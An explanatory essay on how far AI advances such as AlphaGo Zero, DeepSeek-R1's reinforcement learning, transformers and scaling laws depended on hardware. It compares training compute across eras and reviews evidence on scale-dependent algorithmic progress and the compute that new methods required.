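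A larger version played 29 million games over 40 days. It made 1,600 passes through its network for each move, and each pass took about 34 billion FLOP. If a game lasted 200 moves, the whole run took 29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 34 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as GPT-3 used three years later. A 2018 OpenAI estimate of about 300,000 times AlexNet's compute is half as large. Learning from a position took the equivalent of three passes, so about 99.8% of the arithmetic went into playing.

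DeepMind divided the hardware in the same way for AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and fewer than a hundred to train the program on them.

Nobody could have trained AlphaGo Zero in the 1990s. ASCI Red would have needed more than 5,000 years at peak speed, and the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet would have needed about 10,000. Later programmers found ways to use less computation. David Wu's KataGo (2019) used about a fiftieth as much as similar programs, but even a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's run would have taken ASCI Red a century. Learning strong Go purely from self-play is therefore one of the strongest examples of AI having to wait for hardware. But researchers in the 1990s also lacked the method, because AlphaGo Zero's way of combining search with a deep network relied on ideas from 2006 and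 later.

### Rewards for reasoning

Language models first learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning can then train them to solve problems. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks whether the answer is right. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way to reason at length. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more reasoning time per question, but published few details of the method.

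The Chinese company DeepSeek described its full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, programming and logic problems without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, plus a separate reward for using the required format.

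The learning rule is a policy gradient. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. Each right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. The computer then makes every token of the right answers a little more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. Newer parts of the method limit how far the probabilities can move in one update, but the basic idea is the same as Williams's.

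Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

The starting accuracy matters because if all the answers to a question are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a question has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving it has only a 1.6% chance. A network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. This is the main argument that policy gradients had to wait for a capable pretrained model.

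Fast feedback matters for language models too. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each solution took too long, and its R1 model was only slightly better at those tasks than the company's earlier model. DeepSeek also tried a search method modelled on AlphaGo, but it did not scale well because a text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and because it was hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning.

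### Direct reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model with 32 billion weights. One was more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other was distillation, in which the model learned to imitate 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1. The table shows the percentage of questions each version got right on the first attempt.

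| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The smaller model was large enough to reason much better than it did after direct reinforcement learning, but it did not find the better solutions by trial and error. A larger model found them and passed on the results. As with the recipe sent back to 1990, using a good method can take far less computing than discovering it.

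Distillation does not need many demonstrations. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training the same 32-billion-weight model on fewer than 1,000 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems. The resulting model beat three versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning alone. But the gap can be smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a test by the French company Mistral on a 24-billion-weight model, in which distillation scored 60.7 on average and reinforcement learning alone scored 58.9. The advantage probably depends on the teacher and on how well each group ran the reinforcement learning.

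DeepSeek's early experiments seem to support the idea that model size is what matters. Reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and worked only when the company moved to models with 32 billion or more. A laboratory that could afford only the small models might have concluded that the method was useless.

But DeepSeek also reports a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model pretrained on a lot of mathematics. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version Qwen had tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, so it could not have learned o1's style of reasoning. The starting model's knowledge of mathematics therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

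### A ceiling that depends on the model

More reinforcement learning cannot fully make up for a weak starting model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is based on experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 57% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million.

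The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, and it accurately predicted the results up to 100,000. A larger model had a higher ceiling. Some changes to the training method also raised the ceiling, while others mainly made the model reach it sooner. A short test can therefore favour the wrong method if the one that learns faster at first has a lower ceiling. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) extends this work by studying how best to allocate the compute used to generate answers.

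### Waiting for a pretrained model

Hardware limits how capable a pretrained model can be, so policy gradients arguably depended on faster hardware indirectly. DeepSeek's training figures partly support this. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed about 100,000 years to do that much computation. By DeepSeek's own figures, pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours and the reinforcement learning that followed took 101,000, or 4% as much, so nearly all the computing went into producing a model that the old method could then improve.

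But an infinitely fast computer would not have given Williams such a model in 1992. The web had barely begun, so there were no trillions of words to train on, and nobody had designed the transformer. DeepSeek's pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, including answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add those answers deliberately, but they were on the web pages it collected. Cheap computing helped create this text, as it helped create the photographs in ImageNet. But if we count everything computers helped produce as hardware, then almost any recent invention had to wait for hardware, and saying so no longer identifies what was missing.

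The small mathematics model suggests that hardware was not the obstacle in the last few years. Qwen reports training its general 7-billion-weight model on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3. The mathematics version needed somewhat more. Someone could therefore have pretrained a similar model in 2020, four years before o1, and then improved it with a learning rule from 1992. They would have needed to know that such a small model was worth training on so much text, and to find a substitute for some of the mathematical data, which Qwen had generated with its earlier models.

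## Transformers and gains that appear only at scale

The transformer appeared in 2017, when laboratories already had more computing power than it needed, which makes it a poor example of an idea that waited for hardware. But its advantage over older designs seems to grow with the size of the training run, so researchers with small computers could easily have underestimated it. It is therefore the best of the four cases for judging how much researchers can learn about large experiments from small ones.

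### One token at a time

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, as a running memory. It computes each new state from the next token and the previous state, so it cannot process the tenth token until it has finished the ninth. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It uses extra sets of weights, called gates, to control how much of the old state to keep at each step.

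This order suits a GPU badly because a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps, one after another, and each step contains too little arithmetic to keep the whole chip busy. Processing many texts at once helps until the memory is full. The long chain of steps also makes learning harder. Information from the first token has to survive 999 updates to affect the output at the last token, and backpropagation has to send the error back through the same steps.

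### Attention, step by step

Attention connects every token directly to every other token. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help with this token, the key encodes what information the token can supply, and the value is that information. Training sets the weights that produce all three.

Take the word "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired", and consider only three of the earlier words. If each list has four numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

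1. The query for "it" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key for "cat" is (2, 1, 3, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a score of 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. Suppose "slept" scores 2 and "because" scores 0.
2. The computer divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists, which is 2. The scores become 2, 1 and 0.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The proportions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
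4. The output for "it" is 0.67 times the value for "cat", plus 0.24 times the value for "slept", plus 0.09 times the value for "because".

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the calculation for all tokens at once as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per token and d is the length of each query. The division in step 2 matters because long lists tend to produce large scores. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, where its slope is almost zero, and training would get little signal, as happens with sigmoid units.

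A transformer doesn't need to finish processing one token before starting the next, so a GPU can handle a whole text with a few large matrix multiplications. The full text is available during training, so the model can learn to predict every token in it at the same time. The program sets the proportions for later tokens to zero so that the model cannot copy the tokens it is predicting. After training, the model still has to generate new text one token at a time.

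For a text of n tokens with d numbers per token, an attention layer takes about n² × d operations and a recurrent layer takes about n × d². A sentence of 50 tokens with 512 numbers each needs 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. At 5,120 tokens, attention needs ten times as many operations as recurrence.

A transformer layer runs attention several times in parallel with different weights, then applies a small ordinary network to each position. Attention ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

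### Where the parts came from

In the early 1990s Schmidhuber described fast-weight networks, in which one network sets temporary weights in another while it reads. In hindsight, they were close to attention without the softmax step. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network so it could use any part of the original sentence when choosing each word of the translation. Over the next few years, according to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers mostly modified such mechanisms or applied them to other tasks.

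Vaswani's team, mostly at Google, removed the recurrent part. They also used two recent techniques for training deep networks: residual connections (2015), which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation (2016), which keeps the numbers inside the network in a similar range. The transformer therefore came three years after attention was introduced for translation and about a year after the last of its main parts.

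The team designed the Transformer for the chips they had. An older way of scoring tokens needs about as much arithmetic in theory, but they chose dot products because fast matrix multiplication code already existed. Other groups were using convolution to try to reduce the number of steps that had to run one after another. GPUs therefore help explain why researchers were looking for a design like the Transformer.

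### Eight GPUs and three and a half days

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models to translate English into German, using 4.5 million pairs of sentences, and into French, using 36 million. They used one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The base model had 65 million weights and trained for 12 hours, while the big one had 213 million and trained for three and a half days. The table gives each system's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how much its output overlaps with human translations. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks.

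| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Compute, German (FLOP) | Compute, French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
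| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In German, even the base model beat every rival with less compute. In French, the base model came last, and the big model's lead is less certain because the paper gives its score as 41.8 in some places and 41.0 in another. At 41.0, it would be slightly behind both ensembles.

The compute figures are training time multiplied by chip speed, so they include time when the chips were partly idle. Counting 6 FLOP per weight for each token gives only about 10¹⁸ FLOP for the base model, since each token passes through roughly half of the network.

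### Whether it could have come earlier

From 2014 at the latest, translation researchers had hardware fast enough to train a transformer, but they didn't have the design. Vaswani and colleagues put the speed of the K80, a GPU that NVIDIA released in late 2014, at 2.8 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 9.5 trillion for the P100. Eight K80s would have trained the base model in 41 hours and the big one in 12 days. Even the two gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could have trained the base model in about 12 days, if programmers had fed in the text in portions small enough to fit in the cards' memory. The rival systems show that translation researchers already had access to up to 50 times as much compute as the big transformer used.

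Training the base Transformer would have taken a 1998 PC about 460 years, and the supercomputer ASCI Red two months at a tenth of its peak speed. Nobody in the 1990s could have developed fast-weight networks into a full-size translation system with training runs that long. Researchers might still have noticed the advantage in a much smaller experiment, if it is large enough to show up at that scale.

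### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a better training method is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old method's result. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 5.

Suppose the old method's error falls with compute C as a·C^(−α), and the new one's falls as b·C^(−β). "Error" here means the part that training can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The new method matches the old one when it uses an amount of compute C′ such that

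b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α), so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).

The gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, so the new method is a scale-dependent improvement.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted such curves to both designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for a transformer with modern components. With these values, the formula gives a gain of about 0.00024 × C^0.28. The gain is 7 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, 26 at 10¹⁸ and 94 at 10²⁰. These results are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

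### Transformers against LSTMs

The experiments behind those curves were small. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on text from the web. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At about 10¹⁷ FLOP it needed 29 times as much, and the researchers extrapolate to 77 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. They counted FLOP rather than running time, so these ratios don't include the time transformers save by fitting GPUs better.

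They wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That adds up to a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023's large models, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text
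- 2.6-fold from all the other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding position

The gains from transformers and from rebalancing both grow with scale. Together they account for a gain of about 1,300-fold, or 10.4 of the total 11.7 doublings (88%). At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain attributed to hardware over ten years.

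The extrapolation goes from runs of around 10¹⁷ FLOP to one about 100,000 times larger. With the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller would reduce the total from 3,360 to 485, and making it 25% larger would raise the total to 35,860. The share due to scale-dependent changes would vary much less.

The LSTM may also need a better test. Gundlach and colleagues used a single one-layer design. A two-layer version did worse, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. Training sent the error back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have kept the LSTM from learning longer connections. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably helped it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens and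 found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

The 88% figure may understate how much of the progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their weights for each token, give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, so its size is still very uncertain.

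### What older computers would have shown

The fitted curves also give a rough idea of what researchers would have seen if they had known both designs earlier. The table shows how much less compute a transformer would have needed to match an LSTM trained for 30 days.

| Machine | Compute in 30 days (FLOP) | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Late-1980s workstation | 2.9 × 10¹² | 0.7 |
| 1998 PC | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 |
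| AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 34 |

The LSTM would have looked slightly better on the workstation, but on the PC the transformer would have won by about a factor of two, a gap that a sceptic could have attributed to more careful tuning. Both estimates extrapolate below the range of the experiments, so they might be far off. By 2012, the difference would have been hard to miss. Forethought likewise argues that, at today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly fail to notice.

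Slow hardware could therefore have hidden the value of attention in the 1990s, even from someone who had the whole design. This dependence on hardware is subtler than AlexNet's, because the experiment would have run but produced a misleading result.

### Sorting improvements by scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort improvements into two groups. They call a change compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts in small runs but helps a lot in large ones. They put the transformer in the compute-dependent group, with a gain of 20 to 50. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary of the work, suggested that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

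They tested several changes to a small language model at two sizes. Multi-query attention shares keys and values to save memory, sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others, and rotary encoding marks positions by rotating the queries and keys. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves less data.

| Change | Their label | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
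|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

These results give the classification little support. Neither compute-dependent change reached a gain of 1, so the experiment did not show the large benefit that defines the group. The combined gain from the "independent" changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, which suggests that they depend on scale too. The figures are also inconsistent, because at the larger size both compute-dependent changes ended with a lower error than the unmodified model, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped every run after 50,000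 steps, although they say full training takes about 600,000.

They did not test the transformer itself. Their range of 20 to 50 comes from the 2017 translation results, where they compared single transformers with ensembles, so part of the gain comes simply from training one network instead of several. They also give 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP as the training compute of a French translation system, when the figure belongs to a German one. A comparison at one scale also cannot show that a gain grows with scale. They cite better evidence from a 2021 study of speech models, which found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small sizes. Together with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, that study makes a reasonable case that the transformer's gain grows with scale, but it does not establish a general rule about the most valuable ideas.

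### Seeing a better slope in small runs

If the best improvements can be confirmed only in large runs, a shortage of compute would also slow automated researchers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected in Josephson's article that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. They don't need a method to be much better in a small run if a series of increasingly large runs shows its error falling faster.

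The comparison with LSTMs supports Davidson. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the LSTM's removable error by 14% and the transformer's by 19%. Starting from the error in the smaller runs, one such increase opens a gap of about 0.17. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that runs differing only in their random starting weights vary by about 0.02, so a short series of runs would show that the transformer improves faster. The largest transformer in the series by Gundlach and colleagues took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which AlexNet's graphics cards could have done in a little over two days.

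Most scaling studies have not looked for such differences. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) points out that each earlier study used a single version of the transformer. Jeff Dean, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, says that researchers at Google test many ideas at small scale, try the promising ones at medium scale and then move those that succeed to larger experiments. Unless somebody looks at how results change with scale, this process will drop an idea that loses slightly in the first round, even if it would win at a larger scale.

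### When small runs misled

The best-known failure of extrapolation concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. By that rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should use more than five times as many weights but less than twice as much text.

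Laboratories followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights, 60% more than GPT-3, but trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that weights and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. With 10,000 times more compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 830 times larger and the text 12 times longer, while Hoffmann's makes both 100 times larger.

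They tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens but used about the same compute as Gopher. It did better on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Their fitted formula shows why:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For Gopher, the term for model size is 0.05 and the term for text is 0.25, so most of the avoidable error came from training on too little text. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the total is 1.94, down from Gopher's 1.99.

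*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per weight, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Other groups have since replicated the finding that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. Many developers now use far more tokens per weight because smaller models are cheaper to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the amount in Hoffmann's rule.

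Part of the mistake came from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. Training normally makes smaller adjustments as it goes on, and they used the same schedule for shrinking them in every run, whatever its length. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the error measured partway through such a run is higher than the error of a shorter run with its own schedule. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the fitted trend. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, another part of the mistake came from leaving embeddings out of the count of weights. Embeddings make up over 90% of a very small model but only about 5% of one with 1.5 billion weights, so omitting them bends the trend for small models.

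The difference between the two rules was also hard to see in small runs, where they perform almost equally well. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Hoffmann's fit, switching to the better rule brings no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². Kaplan and colleagues warned that their laws had to break down eventually, at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP by their highly uncertain estimate. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but training GPT-3 took more than a third of that compute in the same year.

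Yet Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the error by extrapolating. The largest runs in their most direct comparison of model sizes took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the researchers correctly predicted that a smaller model would do better with about 190 times as much compute. Better experimental design therefore mattered as much as larger runs, which favours Davidson's side of the argument. But those runs were small only compared with Gopher, since each of the largest took 130 times as much compute as the big transformer of 2017. Josephson similarly replies to Davidson that leading laboratories now call an experiment on dozens or hundreds of top GPUs small, and that it is at this middle scale that they can probably recognise a scale-dependent improvement.

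## Ideas that came later than the hardware, or needed little of it

Several methods that made deep networks trainable would have run on computers much older than the methods. They take a few lines of code and add little computation, yet researchers adopted most of them only between 2010 and 2015. Other important ideas needed computing power, but far less than the largest training runs of their day used.

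### Small changes that made deep networks work

A rectified unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron had such units, but people who trained networks with backpropagation mostly used S-shaped units, such as the sigmoid, until about 2010. An active rectified unit passes the error signal back at full strength, while a sigmoid weakens it at least fourfold. A rectified unit also takes less computation.

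The signal can still fade or explode if the random starting weights have the wrong size. In a network with 20 layers of 100 rectified units and weights of typical size w, each unit adds up 100 products with random signs. These partly cancel, so the typical sum is √100 × w = 10w times the typical input. The units then set about half of the sums to zero, which lowers the typical size by a factor of √2. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal by 10w/√2, or about 7.1w. With w = 0.1, a thousandth of the signal is left after 20 layers. With w = 0.2 it grows a thousandfold, and with w = 0.14 it stays about the same.

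For n inputs, the right size for the initial weights is √(2/n), a rule that Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2015. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had published a rule for S-shaped units in 2010, and LeCun and colleagues had given similar advice in 1998. Sending one input through the example's 200,000 weights takes 400,000 FLOP, or less than half a second on the late-1980s workstation, so anyone who suspected the problem could have found the rule in an afternoon.

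Residual connections, which He and colleagues also introduced in 2015, add a layer's input to its output. If a small change in an ordinary layer's input changes its output by a tenth as much, the layer passes back 0.1 times the error signal, and a stack of 20 such layers passes back 10⁻²⁰ times the signal. Adding a residual connection to each layer raises its factor to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the factor for the whole stack to about 6.7. The LSTM of 1997 carried its state from one step to the next in a similar way.

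Kaiming He and colleagues showed that an ordinary 56-layer network made more errors on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures than a 20-layer one, even on its training pictures. With residual connections, the deeper network did better. Training the 56-layer version took roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would take two hours on AlexNet's graphics cards but almost three years on a 1998 PC. It was therefore easy to see the fading signal on very old machines, but hard to see the gain in accuracy on pictures.

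Two other methods from these years are just as simple. Dropout (2012) switches off random units during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Batch normalisation (2015) rescales the numbers inside the network to have the same average and spread across each group of training examples. Dropout and rectified units helped in Karpathy's modernised version of the 1989 digit reader, a network that a workstation of the time could have trained.

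Slow hardware may still have delayed these discoveries indirectly, because few people had reason to study signals in 20-layer networks when a three-layer network took days to train.

Together, such improvements greatly reduced the computing needed to match older results. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes an OpenAI report of May 2020, which found that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computing 11 times cheaper. With the methods of 2020, ASCI Red at a tenth of its peak speed could have matched AlexNet in 16 hours instead of a month. A 1998 PC would have needed five years instead of 216. If a department had the training images and 60 such PCs, it might have matched AlexNet in a month.

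### What 36 inventions cost

The most systematic evidence on how much compute new methods need comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 methods used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading models with published weights. For each method, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models described in the original paper, including those built only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The table gives a few examples.

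| Method | Year | Compute for the experiments, FLOP | Hardware, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (builds tokens out of pieces of words) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| PTD-P (splits a model over thousands of GPUs) | 2021 | negligible | 479,000 |
| Hoffmann's scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not reported |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,500 |
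| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not reported |

Nine of the 36 methods took negligible compute. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors only had to check the speed, not train a whole model. Some still needed thousands of GPUs for a short time.

For the other 27, the compute behind each method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Barnett puts the growth in computing per dollar at only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

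He then asked how many of the methods would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half used no more than the roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half also needed no more than eight H100s, the standard data-centre GPU of 2023. He concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips would probably not slow it much in rival countries.

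His full list is less encouraging for anyone working under such limits. Only 11 to 14 of the 36 methods fit under both caps, depending on three borderline or incompletely reported cases. The hardware estimate also leaves out 13 methods whose papers do not report the hardware, and 12 of those used more compute than GPT-2. Newer methods also used more compute. All eight from 2024 exceeded GPT-2's, seven of them by a factor of more than 30. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median method of 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, though that is still 10 to 100 times less than the training of leading models in 2025.

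Published experiments also account for only part of the compute used to develop a method. Papers rarely report the ideas that failed along the way, and other groups often do the compute-intensive work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Barnett's list leaves out the earlier research that each method built on and the methods that companies keep secret. It covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show how much compute it takes to develop new reinforcement learning methods.

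On the other hand, the researchers may have used more compute than they needed because they had it. DeepSeek, for example, tested some of its methods on very large models because it was building such models anyway. If their compute were capped, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

These errors would have to be very large to change the overall result, because the methods used between about 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Of the 36 methods, 21 fit within GPT-2's compute. That number would fall to 15 if every method took ten times as much compute as its paper reports, and rise to 25 if a tenth of the reported compute would have been enough.

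### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest shows in more detail what people can discover with small runs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants compete to train a language model on eight H100s until its error on a collection of web text falls to 3.28, in as little time as possible. At that error, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 4%, taken as a geometric mean. Entrants can change almost anything except the text, and they must submit enough runs to show that their result was not luck.

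A program by Karpathy trained a network with 124 million weights in 45 minutes. Starting from it, 36 contributors set 77 speed records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the records.

These are tiny experiments by current standards. The three-minute record of early 2025 used 730 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's training took. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites a rental price of $3.44 per GPU-hour, at which 1.43 minutes on eight H100s costs less than a dollar.

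Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR sorted the records with the help of an AI model and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it 3.0 times faster, and new inventions made it 1.6 times faster. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speedup of 31 times. One contributor got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released library. New inventions became more common after contributors had used up the known techniques.

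The contest also provides rare evidence of the failures that papers leave out. METR later interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% of speedup took 16 hours of work. Compounded to the 33-fold speedup that contributors had reached by then, that is about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, this labour would cost more than $800,000, while each experiment cost a few dollars, so ideas and working time were probably scarcer here than compute.

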